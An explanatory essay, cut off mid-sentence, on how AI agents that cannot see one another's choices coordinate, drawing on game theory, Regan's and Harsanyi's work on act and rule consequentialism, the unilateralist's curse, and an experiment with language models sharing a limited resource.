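# Coordination among AI agents that cannot observe one another's choices, and whether shared rules solve it

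## What does it mean to coordinate without seeing one another's choices?

In a coordination problem, the best choice for each agent depends on what the others choose, and more than one combination of choices is stable. The economist Thomas Schelling described many of these problems in 1960, and the philosopher David Lewis based a theory of convention on them in 1969. People who build software agents now encounter them in practice.

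Suppose an operator starts two software agents on separate machines. Each must process half of a dataset and save the result as JSON or CSV, two common text formats. A third program will then merge the halves, but only if the formats match. Either format would work, but neither agent can see which one the other picks. If one saves JSON and the other saves CSV, the job fails, even though both agents understood the task and had the same goal.

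### Reading a payoff table

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on several parties, represents such a case as a table. Agent A picks a row and agent B picks a column. Each cell holds two numbers, called payoffs. The first is what the outcome is worth to A, and the second is what it is worth to B.

| | B saves JSON | B saves CSV |
|---|---|---|
| **A saves JSON** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
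| **A saves CSV** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both save JSON, the result is the top left cell, and each gets 1. If A saves JSON and B saves CSV, the result is the top right cell, and each gets nothing. The same table appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), where two people want to dine together. Each must go to one of two restaurants, and neither cares which.

In Osborne's *Nash Equilibrium* (2002), a textbook chapter, payoffs only rank the outcomes. Payoffs of 1, 2 and 10 mean that a player likes the third outcome best and the first least, but they don't measure how strongly. When an agent has to weigh probabilities, a ranking is not enough, and the sizes of the gaps between payoffs also matter.

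An agent's best response is the act that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here, A's best response is to save in the same format as B, whether that is JSON or CSV. Since A cannot see B's choice, it has to estimate the probability *p* that B will save JSON. Saving JSON is then worth *p* to A on average, and saving CSV is worth 1 − *p*, so A should save JSON if *p* is above one half and CSV if it is below. At exactly one half, A has no reason to prefer either format. If both agents choose by tossing a fair coin, they will match half the time. If they pick at random from a hundred formats, they will match once in a hundred times on average.

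A combination of acts is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, if no agent could do better by changing its own act alone. The table has two equilibria, one where both agents save JSON and one where both save CSV. The mismatched cells are not equilibria, because either agent could make the formats match by switching alone. But if both switch, they mismatch again.

Agents can know where the equilibria are and still not know which one to aim for. In Osborne's account of equilibrium, each player chooses well given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. He supposes that players form these beliefs through long experience of playing the same game against changing opponents. Two agents that an operator started a minute ago may have no such experience, so their beliefs about each other could be wrong.

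The format case is a matching game, in which the agents succeed by doing the same thing, whereas in a role-splitting game they succeed by doing different things. The encyclopedia's example is a dropped phone call, after which one person must call back and the other must wait. If both call, each hears a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody talks. Two software agents face a similar choice when each must take a different one of two tasks.

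### Same goal, unseen choices

This problem differs from the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known problem in game theory. In Osborne's version, each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore inform and serve three years each, though they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent. Their goals conflict, and seeing each other's choices would not help them, whereas in the format case it would be enough for one agent to see the other's choice.

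Some cases lie in between. Osborne mentions two merging firms that use different computer technologies. Both would rather share one technology than run two, but each would prefer that they share its own. The agents in the format case have no such conflict, so better motives could not have prevented their failure.

Agents can coordinate easily if they can talk to or watch each other. For example, if two agents need to use the same file format, agent A can send agent B the word "JSON", or B can open A's output folder and copy the format.

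Textbooks often call games in which players cannot see one another's choices "simultaneous-move" games, but the label is misleading. Osborne explains that the model does not include time, and that players choose "simultaneously" only in the sense that none of them knows the others' choices when she makes her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) likewise notes that players who cannot observe each other must choose *as if* at the same moment. If agent A saves its file on Monday and agent B saves its own on Thursday without being able to see A's, they face the same payoff table as if they had saved in the same second.

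In *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, the economist Sugden retells a railway example of this problem from a 1975 paper by the philosopher David Gauthier. In 1910 a traveller is going from Leicester to London, and a friend has agreed to meet her train at five past twelve. When it is too late to contact each other, both realise that two trains arrive at that minute, a Midland train at St Pancras station and a Great Central train at Marylebone. She must choose before she boards. Her friend may choose an hour later, but this doesn't help because the friend learns nothing in that hour.

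If B can look at A's file, the order in which they choose determines the outcome. A can save in whichever format it likes, knowing that B will look and copy it. So an unobserved choice is one that an agent makes without seeing, or being able to influence, what the other agents choose.

Agents that cannot see one another's choices may still know a good deal about each other. Suppose a married couple get separated in a department store and neither can see where the other is heading. If both love cappuccino, and both know it, each can expect to find the other at the coffee bar.

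### Common knowledge, focal points and conventions

The couple's success depends on more than each knowing the other's tastes. Suppose every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each thinks she is the only one who knows. Then one of them announces it to the room. Nobody has learned anything new about the instructor, but now everyone knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. This is called common knowledge, and the example comes from the encyclopedia's entry on it.

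Coordination seems to require something like common knowledge. Saving JSON makes sense for A only if A expects B to save JSON, and B will do that only if B expects A to do the same. So A needs to expect that B expects A to save JSON, and so on without end. Common knowledge that both will save JSON would supply all these expectations at once. But the students got their common knowledge from an announcement, and the two agents cannot make one, so they can rely only on what they had in common before the choice arose.

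People coordinate surprisingly well using what they already share. Schelling asked how two people should meet in New York City if they had not arranged a place. He told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond in an interview that he designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without any communication. According to an article from the American Economic Association, many of the students he informally surveyed gave the same answer: under the clock in Grand Central Station, at noon.

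Schelling called such an answer a focal point, meaning an option that stands out to all the agents, so that each expects the others to choose it. He wrote that "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key". In the railway case, Gauthier thought that the Midland train would stand out because travellers on that route would probably know that the Midland ran more trains and carried more passengers. Neither friend cares about that, and it doesn't change the payoffs. Sugden notes that the names of the options are irrelevant in a conventional analysis. The names matter to the friends only because each can guess that the other will notice the same thing.

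*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. Two agents each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

A focal point can work the first time a problem comes up. When the same problem keeps coming up, a group may settle into a convention. A convention is a regularity that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it, even though another regularity would have worked as well or nearly as well. Drivers in the United States keep to the right. Keeping to the left would work as well if everyone did it, but a driver who tries it alone risks a collision. Lewis explained that a convention lasts because the agents' expectations support one another. Having a workable alternative distinguishes conventions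 from habits such as eating and sleeping, which everybody shares but nobody could replace with something equally good. A convention can also form without anyone directing it, as in the prisoner-of-war camps cited in the encyclopedia's entry on convention, where inmates came to use a single currency, such as cigarettes.

### When AI agents are in this position

Software agents often have better communication channels than lost spouses do. A designer can give them a shared file, a message queue or a supervisor that hands out the work. The problem arises in its pure form only when those channels are missing.

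One such case is a job that an operator splits among several running copies, or instances, of a single language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each instance works from its own context, the text it has when it produces an answer. What one instance writes does not enter another's context unless the operator links them. Whether being copies helps the instances coordinate is a separate question, since they may well lean towards the same choice without one's choice causing another's.

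Agents from different developers may meet with no shared communication channel and no record of what the other usually does. Even two agents built on the same model can have different prompts, roles or partial views of a task. Aharon and colleagues point out that agents that differ in these ways, or in their models, may face many equally valid actions and succeed only if they choose the same one.

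Even when agents have a communication channel, it can be of little use because a radio link drops or a message takes more time than they have. Aharon and colleagues describe a search for a missing person in which a human commander, drones and planners built on language models act under time pressure with incomplete information. They may all need to converge on an obvious spot, such as the person's last known location. The agents must match people as well as each other, and what stands out to a language model may not stand out to the commander.

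### Two answers to what each member should do

The moral theories that matter here are forms of consequentialism, which assess conduct by the goodness of its consequences. Under act-consequentialism, an act is right if no other act available to the agent has better consequences. Under rule-consequentialism, an act is right if it is allowed by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. The best-known forms, act-utilitarianism and rule-utilitarianism, count only well-being as good.

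Both definitions give a standard of rightness, a test that sorts right acts from wrong ones. This differs from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains that hardly any act-consequentialists recommend deciding by working out the consequences of each option. Agents often lack the information, gathering it may take more effort than the decision is worth, and hurried or biased agents miscalculate. People might also stop trusting one another if they knew that their neighbours would break any promise whenever doing so seemed to have better consequences, though philosophers disagree about this. So most act-consequentialists tell people to decide by familiar rules, such as those against lying and stealing.

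An act can then be wrong by the standard even when the agent follows the recommended procedure. In Hooker (2020), *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, a boss asks an employee whether he left early the day before. The employee follows the rule against lying and admits it. The boss is annoyed, and a lie would have done more good. By the act-consequentialist standard the employee did the wrong thing, even though he followed the procedure that act-consequentialists recommend. Hooker also compares a procedure that leads to 990 perfect acts and 10 disastrous ones with another that leads to 1,000 acts, each slightly short of the best. The second may well do more good overall, even though it never picks the best act.

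So an agent's habit of deciding by rules doesn't show which standard it is based on. The two views still differ over how to choose the rules. In Hooker's terms, act-consequentialism is individualist here, because the right procedure for you is the one that has the best consequences if *you* adopt it. Rule-consequentialism is collectivist, and tests a procedure by what would happen if everyone adopted it. This difference may matter little for a person deciding whether to lie to the boss, but it matters a lot for the two agents. "Always save JSON" is the best procedure for A to adopt only if B's procedure also leads to JSON, so under the individualist test the agents face the original problem again, this time in choosing procedures rather than actions.

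A dispute in ethics is therefore relevant to agents that have no moral disagreement. If the payoffs in a table measure how good each outcome is overall, agents with one shared goal are in the same position as a group of perfectly conscientious consequentialists, and both views apply to each agent. Sugden illustrates the difference with two footballers on the same team. One can pass left or right, the other must run left or right to meet the ball, and they have no time to communicate. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both go left, an 11 per cent chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. Before the match the coach tells them both to go right. The first player objects that right is a good move for him only if his teammate also goes right, and that the coach has not given his teammate a reason to go right either.

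The objection applies the act-consequentialist standard quite faithfully, even if it sounds perverse. Using a game like this one, the legal philosopher David Hodgson argued in 1967 that act-utilitarianism cannot give either player a decisive reason to go right, while rule-utilitarianism prescribes going right for both. Gauthier rejected Hodgson's approach.

Even rule-consequentialism doesn't settle which of the two file formats the agents should use, because "everyone saves JSON" and "everyone saves CSV" would turn out equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theory that breaks ties between moral codes in favour of the one closest to the morality people already accept. By the same reasoning, the agents would choose whichever format is already more common, provided both know which one that is.

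## Why do agents with the same goal still fail?

In the file-format case, the two matches were equally good, so the agents could fail only by not matching. If one match is better than the other, they can also do badly by matching on the worse one. Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) illustrates this with two agents called Whiff and Poof.

### Matching on the worse option

Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button they can push or leave alone. Neither can influence what the other does. The outcome is worth 10 units if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Both agents care only about this value, so each cell of the payoff table needs just one number.

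| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

If both agents push, each is doing the best it can given the other's choice, because the total would drop from 10 to 0 if either alone held back. If only Whiff pushes, neither is doing the best it can, because Whiff could raise the total from 0 to 6 by holding back, and Poof could raise it to 10 by pushing. The same is true with the roles reversed.

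In the remaining case, neither agent pushes, and the total is 6. If Whiff or Poof alone had pushed, the total would have been 0. So each agent is again doing the best it can, given what the other does, yet together they get 4 units less than they could have.

Two well-meaning agents can end up with the worse outcome because of what they expect from each other. If Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability *p*, pushing is worth 10*p* on average and not pushing is worth 6(1 − *p*), so pushing is better only if *p* is above 3/8. If each agent thinks the other is less likely than that to push, both hold back, and each has predicted the other correctly. Two software agents could get stuck in the same way if an old file format works but a new one works better. Each saves in the old format because it expects the other to, and the merge succeeds, so neither gets any sign that its expectation led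 to a worse result.

A bad outcome gets harder to escape with more agents. Regan discusses a case from the philosopher Gerald Barnes, in which 1,000 people live under a dictator. If at least 500 rise up together, the dictator falls. If fewer do, the rebels are executed and nothing changes. When nobody rebels, no one could improve matters by rebelling alone, even though everyone might be glad to see the dictator go.

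### What act-utilitarianism does and doesn't guarantee

Regan uses Whiff and Poof to test act-utilitarianism. He leaves open which consequences count as good, so his results apply to act-consequentialism in general. In his terms, an agent *satisfies* a theory if it does what the theory requires, whatever it believed or intended. What Whiff must do to satisfy act-utilitarianism therefore depends only on what Poof actually does, not on Whiff's estimate of *p*.

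He then defines two properties that a moral theory might have:

- **PropAU:** any agent who satisfies the theory brings about the best result that this agent could bring about, given how everyone else behaves.
- **PropCOP:** if all agents satisfy the theory, together they bring about the best result that any combination of their acts could produce.

Act-utilitarianism has PropAU more or less by definition, since an agent satisfies it by doing whatever has the best consequences given what the others do. But it lacks PropCOP, because agents can all satisfy it without producing the best result they could together. For example, if neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, both satisfy act-utilitarianism, because neither could improve the result by pushing alone. Yet the result is worth only 6, when they could have got 10 by both pushing.

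Regan calls act-utilitarianism "indeterminate" because in some cases several combinations of acts satisfy it but differ in value. If you knew only that Whiff and Poof had both acted rightly, you couldn't tell whether the total was 10 or 6. This differs from the old complaint that act-utilitarianism is hard to apply, because neither agent has misapplied it. Regan thinks the problem is common and probably affects paying taxes, voting and saving resources in a shortage.

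He also proves, in act-utilitarianism's favour, that whenever a group achieves the best result open to it, every member satisfies the theory. Suppose a group has achieved its best result but one member, Smith, has not satisfied act-utilitarianism. Then Smith could have made the result better by acting differently. But that means the group could have had a better result, which contradicts the assumption that it already had the best one.

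Universal act-utilitarianism is therefore always compatible with the best result, but doesn't guarantee it. If the agents share one goal, the best cell in the payoff table is always an equilibrium, though other equilibria may be worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, mutual silence is not an equilibrium. Regan thought critics of act-utilitarianism had often mistaken the lack of a guarantee for an obstacle to the best result, while its defenders had assumed that compatibility was enough to guarantee it.

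The proof depends on counting only the difference that an agent's own act makes. Peter Singer and others had suggested instead that everyone who contributes to a joint achievement should get an equal share of the credit. In Regan's counterexample, a benefit worth 50 units requires at least 60 participants, and anyone who stays out can produce 1 unit alone. Fifty-nine people are already taking part. If Jones joins them, his share of the credit is 50/60, which is less than 1, so the equal-shares view implies that he should stay out, even though joining would secure all 50 units.

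Commenters on *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post on Regan's book, debated whether a moral theory is flawed if it lacks PropCOP, the guarantee that people who all follow the theory will together produce the best outcome they can. One commenter thought that act-utilitarians would get stuck at the outcome worth 6 only if they had no chance to communicate, and that people in that position may have acted quite appropriately even though they missed the best outcome. The blogger replied that something must be wrong if two people can each know that the other successfully follows the correct moral theory and still reach the wrong outcome.

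The philosopher Toby Ord suggested applying "ought" to sets of agents as well as to individuals. He said the pair ought to push even when it isn't true of either agent alone that it ought to. This describes the situation well but doesn't help much with designing the agents, since each still has to choose its own act.

A theory can also have PropCOP without PropAU. If a theory required only that each agent do its part in the best overall pattern, Whiff would have to push even when Poof did not, and the total would be 0 instead of 6. Regan wanted a theory whose followers would do the best they could as a group, however many of them there were. He called this property adaptability and devised a theory to provide it.

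### Failing to divide the roles

Regan's second table describes a job that needs one agent, and that goes slightly worse if two do it.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 3 | 4 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 4 | 0 |

If both push, either could raise the total from 3 to 4 by holding back. If neither pushes, either could raise it from 0 to 4 by pushing. The only equilibria are the two outcomes where exactly one agent pushes, and both are worth 4. Regan points out that universal act-utilitarianism guarantees the best result here, since both agents can satisfy it only if exactly one of them pushes. But this is of little use to Whiff in advance, because Whiff should do the opposite of what Poof does and doesn't know what that will be.

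The agents can't solve this by both following the same fixed rule, such as "push". If both push, they get 3, and if both hold back, they get 0. Suppose each agent treats the other as equally likely to push or hold back. Pushing is then worth 3.5 on average and holding back is worth 2, so both push and get 3. If each thinks one step further and predicts that the other will reason this way, each holds back to let the other do the job. Because both take this extra step, they get 0 instead of 3.

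Agents that are otherwise alike could choose at random. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart proposed that each agent should randomise in whatever way would be best if all of them did it. Suppose each pushes independently with probability *p*. Both push with probability *p*², and exactly one pushes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The average result is

3*p*² + 4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 5*p*².

The average payoff is highest, at 3.2, when *p* is 0.8. Both agents then push 64 per cent of the time, exactly one pushes 32 per cent of the time, and neither pushes 4 per cent of the time. Neither agent could do better by changing strategy alone, since if Poof pushes with probability 0.8, Whiff averages 3.2 whether he pushes or not. But this is only 0.2 more than they would get if both always pushed. Regan notes that randomising always gives less than 4 on average, because the agents will sometimes make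 the same choice.

They can get 4 every time only if they have different roles. One shared rule can still assign those roles, but it has to refer to some difference between the agents that both know about. For example, under the rule "the agent whose name comes first in the alphabet pushes", Poof would push and Whiff would not.

Randomising works better in large groups, where the deviations partly cancel out. Regan imagines a lawn that people have 1,000 opportunities to cross, where the best number of crossings is about 100. If people cross with probability 1/10 each time, the total will probably be close to 100. But it is awkward to get the probability right. Someone who crosses only if three coin tosses all land heads will cross one time in eight, which could be enough to seriously harm the grass. If the 1,000 opportunities belong to 100 people with ten each, it is simpler for each person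 to cross exactly once, which gives exactly 100 crossings without randomising.

### AI agents and a crowded bar

Economists study a repeated version of this problem called the El Farol Bar problem, which W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. People decide separately whether to go to a bar, and going is worthwhile only if not too many others go. Any prediction that everyone shares makes itself false. For example, if they all expect the bar to be quiet, they all go, and it is crowded.

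*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) replaces the drinkers with language models and the bar with a limited resource such as electricity or computing power. Its 43 experiments each had three or four agents and lasted 30 to 100 rounds. In every round, each agent either requested one unit or stayed out. The system could supply one or two units, and it overloaded if more agents than that requested one.

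The agents could not communicate. They knew the number of players, the system's capacity, and the number of requests in the last five to ten rounds, but not that the other players were language models. The prompts gave them personalities, such as cautious, optimistic or contrarian. The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

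For comparison, Mori and Johnson worked out what would happen if the agents chose at random, each with a probability that made average demand equal to supply. With four agents and two units, that means tossing a fair coin. Three or four agents then make requests in 5 of the 16 equally likely combinations, so the system overloads 31.25 per cent of the time. The language models did worse:

| Four agents, two units | Rounds with an overload |
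|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses | 31.25% |
| Smaller models | 53.8% |
| Larger models | 72.5% |

Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable models may coordinate worse, but they warn that the runs differed in ways other than model size, possibly including the mix of personalities. Personality had a large effect. In runs with three agents and one unit, groups of cautious agents overloaded the system in 25 per cent of rounds and groups of optimists in 89 per cent, compared with 25.9 per cent expected from random choice. All of these groups used the larger models. An uneven mix of personalities could therefore explain the whole gap between the larger and smaller models.

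They suggest that the agents overloaded the system because they reasoned alike. If *N* agents each make a request with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the variance of total demand is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

With four perfectly correlated agents, the variance in total requests is four times what it would be if they were independent. But correlation alone can't explain the larger models' overload rate of 72.5 per cent, because four agents that all followed the same coin toss would overload the system only half the time. An overload takes at least three requests, so the observed rate implies an average of at least 2.2 requests per round for two units. The larger models must have been making requests too often, whether or not their choices were correlated.

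The scoring may have encouraged this. An agent gained a point if it made a request and the system coped, or if it stayed out and the system overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own score, so these agents, unlike Whiff and Poof, did not really share a goal. If four self-interested agents randomise independently, at a rate where requesting and staying out earn the same score on average, each makes a request about 65 per cent of the time and the system overloads in about 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were close to that figure, so their result looks more like ordinary self-interest than a special failure of reasoning.

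Two of Mori and Johnson's figures are also hard to reconcile if they come from the same runs. They sorted the agents into three types by behaviour, and put 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with larger models into one type. Agents of that type contributed to an overload in only 20.6 per cent of rounds on average. But overloads occurred in 72.5 per cent of rounds, so the average agent should have contributed in at least 54 per cent. The experiment shows that language models can share a resource badly when they can't communicate, but it is weak evidence that better models share it worse.

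### One agent acting for all

Whiff and Poof agree about what each outcome is worth, but other agents with the same goal may not, because each has to make its own estimate. Such disagreement becomes dangerous when any one of them can act for the whole group.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. All twenty want what is best for the world. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one decides that the benefits are greater and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for everyone. The paper also gives the real example of wild rabbits in Australia, which many people could have introduced in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin did so, thinking that a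 few could do little harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Suppose an act would be harmful, and each of five agents has a 0.1 probability of wrongly judging it to be good. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is about 0.41. With twenty agents, that probability rises to about 0.88. In general, for *N* agents with error probability *p*, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Bostrom and his co-authors call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

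This can happen even if no agent is selfish or biased. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to become more accurate, but the group acts on its highest estimate, which tends to move further above the truth. The opposite error occurs when a plan needs everyone to take part, because a single refusal stops it. If the plan is good and each of five agents independently has a 0.1 probability of wrongly refusing, it fails 41 per cent of the time.

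As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". An agent acting for the common good should become less willing to act or block something alone. It should hold back enough that, if everyone did the same, the group would no longer be expected to act too often or too rarely.

If the agents can communicate, they can share their evidence or take a vote. In the example with five agents, a majority vote would reduce the probability of the harmful act from 0.41 to less than 0.01. If they can't communicate, each agent can try to predict the result of such a vote and act only if it expects a majority in favour.

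An agent can also correct its own estimate by working out how good the act is likely to be if every other agent has judged it to be bad, since its decision makes a difference only in that case. In one version of the model, a single agent could act on any estimate above zero, but each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. These thresholds assume that the other agents use them too.

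A third method is to let one agent decide. The paper's deliberately silly example is a rule that only the tallest agent may act. If the agents know who is tallest, they don't need to communicate when the choice arises. The rule would reduce the probability of the harmful act from 0.41 to 0.1, though how well it works depends on that one agent's judgement.

The principle can prevent good actions, because people who acted alone have sometimes been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of the others with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have held back if he had followed the result of an imagined vote. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is far from clear that following the principle would have improved history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online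 essay, uses this admission to argue against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that in the past other pressures may already have made people too reluctant to act alone. Both replies are plausible, but neither shows how much conformity a particular group needs.

Another post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues against treating the curse as a flaw in all agents. Bostrom and colleagues would partly agree, because they accept that sufficiently rational agents can allow for it even without communicating. The curse affects agents that act on their own estimates without considering what they could infer if the others did not act.

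However, one agent can't achieve much by changing its behaviour alone. If only one of the five stops acting on its own judgement, the probability of the harmful act falls from 0.41 to 0.34.

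## Why might a shared rule succeed where separate judgement fails?

In the last example, the agents would get the full benefit only if all five held back, and a rule that all five followed would ensure that they did. David Hodgson, who argued in 1967 that act-utilitarianism cannot tell two teammates which way to go, thought that agents need rules for an even more basic reason, because without rules they could not help one another even by talking.

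### Hodgson's circle

In the file-format case, a single message from agent A seemed enough to solve the problem. Suppose A tells B, "I'll save JSON", and both agents are perfect act-consequentialists. Each always does the act with the best consequences, never miscalculates, and knows that the other is the same. Should B believe the message?

1. A will save JSON only if that has the best consequences. Having said that it would is not in itself a reason.
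2. Saving JSON has the best consequences only if B saves JSON too, so A will do it only if A expects B to rely on the message.
3. B will rely on the message only if B expects A to act on it.
4. So A's choice depends on what B expects, and B's expectation depends on what A will choose. Neither agent has anything to start from.

The message leaves both agents where they were before A sent it.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15*, from a 2009 course, presents Hodgson's version of this argument, which is about truth-telling and promising. Telling a stranger when the last train leaves does good only if she believes it. She will believe it only if she thinks the speaker has a reason to tell the truth, and he has one only if he expects her to believe him. If this circularity kept people from relying on statements and promises, the loss would be very bad by act-utilitarianism's own standard.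 Hodgson concluded that people would probably do worse by acting on the act-utilitarian principle than by following more specific moral rules, even if they always applied the principle correctly.

A rule stops this reasoning from being circular. If A follows the rule "do what you said you would do", telling B that it will save JSON gives A a reason to do so, whatever B believes. If B knows that A follows this rule, B can rely on the message.

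In *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, Piper extends the circle to any act whose value depends partly on meeting someone else's expectations, and concludes that the idea of a society of known act-utilitarians is incoherent. That conclusion seems too strong, because the circle gives B no reason to expect A either to keep its word or to break it. If the two agents came to expect honesty from each other, each would do best by being honest. Piper argues that they could not form those expectations by building on precedent, though other philosophers think they could.

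Peter Singer replied that there is only one way to tell the truth but many ways to say something false. Suppose A tells B which of ten file formats it will use, and B is equally likely to believe or disbelieve the message. If A names the format it will really use, B matches it half the time. If A names a different one, B matches only by disbelieving the message and then picking the right format from the other nine, which happens one time in eighteen. So A should tell the truth, and B can work this out and believe it. With only two formats, telling the truth has no advantage, because B can find the right one just as easily by disbelieving a lie. Singer suggested that one could rephrase any question to have more than two answers. The handout questions this, since both parties can ignore extra answers that make no difference to what the listener should do.

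Singer also argued that act-utilitarians would keep promises to support a valuable practice. But one broken promise does little damage to the practice, so this reason would often be too weak. Hodgson thought that people who made a habit of keeping promises, even when breaking them would do more good, had partly given up act-utilitarianism. Most act-consequentialists would answer that such people have given it up only as a way of making decisions and still hold it as the standard of rightness. That is a fair defence of the standard, but it concedes Hodgson's practical point. Agents known to *decide* each act by its consequences would have trouble believing one another, and the proposed remedy is to decide some other way.

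The trouble may arise even if only one agent is an act-utilitarian. Sumner (1969), in a critical notice of Hodgson's *Consequences of Utilitarianism*, describes a version of the argument in which Smith is the only act-utilitarian in his society, and everyone knows it. Hodgson claims that even though Smith never miscalculates, he will sometimes fail to do the act with the best consequences, because what others know about how he chooses prevents him from achieving certain good results.

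### Threats, and a hidden assumption

Hodgson used similar reasoning about punishment. In Regan's version, an act-utilitarian dictator called Rex punishes crimes only to deter later ones. Suppose everyone knows there will be exactly ten opportunities for crime. Rex would not punish a crime at the tenth, because there would be no later crimes to deter. Everyone can work this out in advance, so punishing a crime at the ninth can't make anyone expect punishment at the tenth. Rex would therefore not punish a crime at the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first. Rex never punishes anyone, and potential criminals know this from the start.

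Regan found that this argument tacitly assumes, at every step, that nothing Rex does can change what people expect him to do. If their expectations were fixed, punishment would deter nobody, and act-utilitarianism would be right to forbid it. But if seeing Rex punish one crime makes people more inclined to expect punishment for the next, the argument fails, because punishing the ninth crime might prevent the tenth.

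Regan claims only that act-utilitarians *can* maintain a system of punishment, not that they necessarily will. He thinks act-utilitarianism almost certainly leaves the matter open, as it does for Whiff and Poof. Hodgson's arguments are therefore better evidence that act-utilitarians may fail to build trust than that they must.

### One strategy for everyone

In *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985), the economist John Harsanyi uses the mathematics of decision-making to explain what rules add. In his account, act-utilitarians and rule-utilitarians both try to maximise expected social utility, the average good of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An act-utilitarian takes the strategies of all other utilitarians as given and looks for the best response to them, whereas a rule-utilitarian assumes that all utilitarians will use the same strategy and looks for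 the best one for them to share.

In the first case of Whiff and Poof, an act-utilitarian Whiff has to estimate how likely Poof is to push. A rule-utilitarian Whiff doesn't need the estimate, because he assumes Poof will use the same strategy as him. Among fixed choices, he therefore compares only the two outcomes where they match. They get 10 if both push and 6 if both hold back, so he pushes. If Poof reasons the same way, they get the best result.

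The improvement comes entirely from assuming that both use the same strategy, which the payoff table does not guarantee. If Poof holds back, Whiff's push produces 0. Harsanyi's definition refers to the rule that would produce the highest expected social utility if all morally motivated people followed it in similar situations, so the definition is most useful to agents who have reason to think the others are morally motivated in this sense.

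In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, Harsanyi (1977) identifies three effects that separate rule utilitarianism from act utilitarianism. The *coordination effect* is the benefit of agents choosing acts that fit together, as when Whiff and Poof both push. The *expectation effect* comes from what people can count on others to do, and the *incentive effect* comes from how those expectations change what they are willing to do themselves.

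Harsanyi illustrated the last two with promise-keeping. In a simple case of this kind, Ben lends Ann £1,000 for a year. When the loan falls due, Ann could repay him or give the money to a charity that would do slightly more good with it. If she decides as an act-utilitarian, she counts the harm to Ben and any damage to other people's trust. But if nobody else will hear about the default, that damage may be small enough that she gives the money to the charity.

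A rule-utilitarian compares a general practice of repaying loans with one of repaying only when no other use of the money would do more good. Under the first practice, Ben can make plans that depend on getting his money back (an expectation effect) and is more willing to lend (an incentive effect). Under the second, he might keep his money, and then Ann wouldn't get the loan. Ann can't account for this loss by weighing a single repayment, because by then Ben has already lent her the money.

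Hooker adds that ordinary human bias would make the second practice worse. If Ben expected borrowers to default whenever they had convinced themselves that defaulting was for the best, he would have even less reason to lend. Hodgson's circle arises even among unbiased agents who make no mistakes.

The coordination effect requires only that the agents follow the same rule, while the other two also require people to know, or at least expect, that others follow it. Harsanyi thought that the rules would be public knowledge, because in principle anyone could calculate which set would produce the most good. That seems optimistic for a whole moral code. Two people who agree on the goal and the method might still get different answers, and each would then follow a different "best" rule.

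### The thousand voters

Harsanyi's voting example isolates the coordination effect. In it, 1,000 voters all favour a very valuable measure that passes only if every one of them votes. Voting takes each person a little time and effort. The voters cannot communicate or find out how many others have voted.

Harsanyi considered a measure that would pass only if all 1,000 of its supporters voted. He argued that an act-utilitarian would vote only if reasonably sure that the other 999 would too. Anyone with doubts would stay at home, so the measure would probably fail. Rule-utilitarians would compare everyone voting with everyone staying at home, see that the first was better, and vote.

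Schwarz (2014), in *Consequentialism and voting*, a blog post, tests this with numbers. Suppose voting costs each person 1 unit and the measure is worth 2,000 units in total. If everyone votes, the group gains 2,000 and pays 1,000, leaving 1,000. An act-utilitarian counts everybody's gains and losses, so the totals for the whole group look like this:

| | The other 999 all vote | Only 998 of the others vote |
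|---|---|---|
| **She votes** | 1,000 | −999 |
| **She stays at home** | −999 | −998 |

If all the others vote, her vote improves the total by 1,999 units. If any of them stays at home, it wastes 1 unit. Let *q* be the probability that all the others vote. Voting is better on average if

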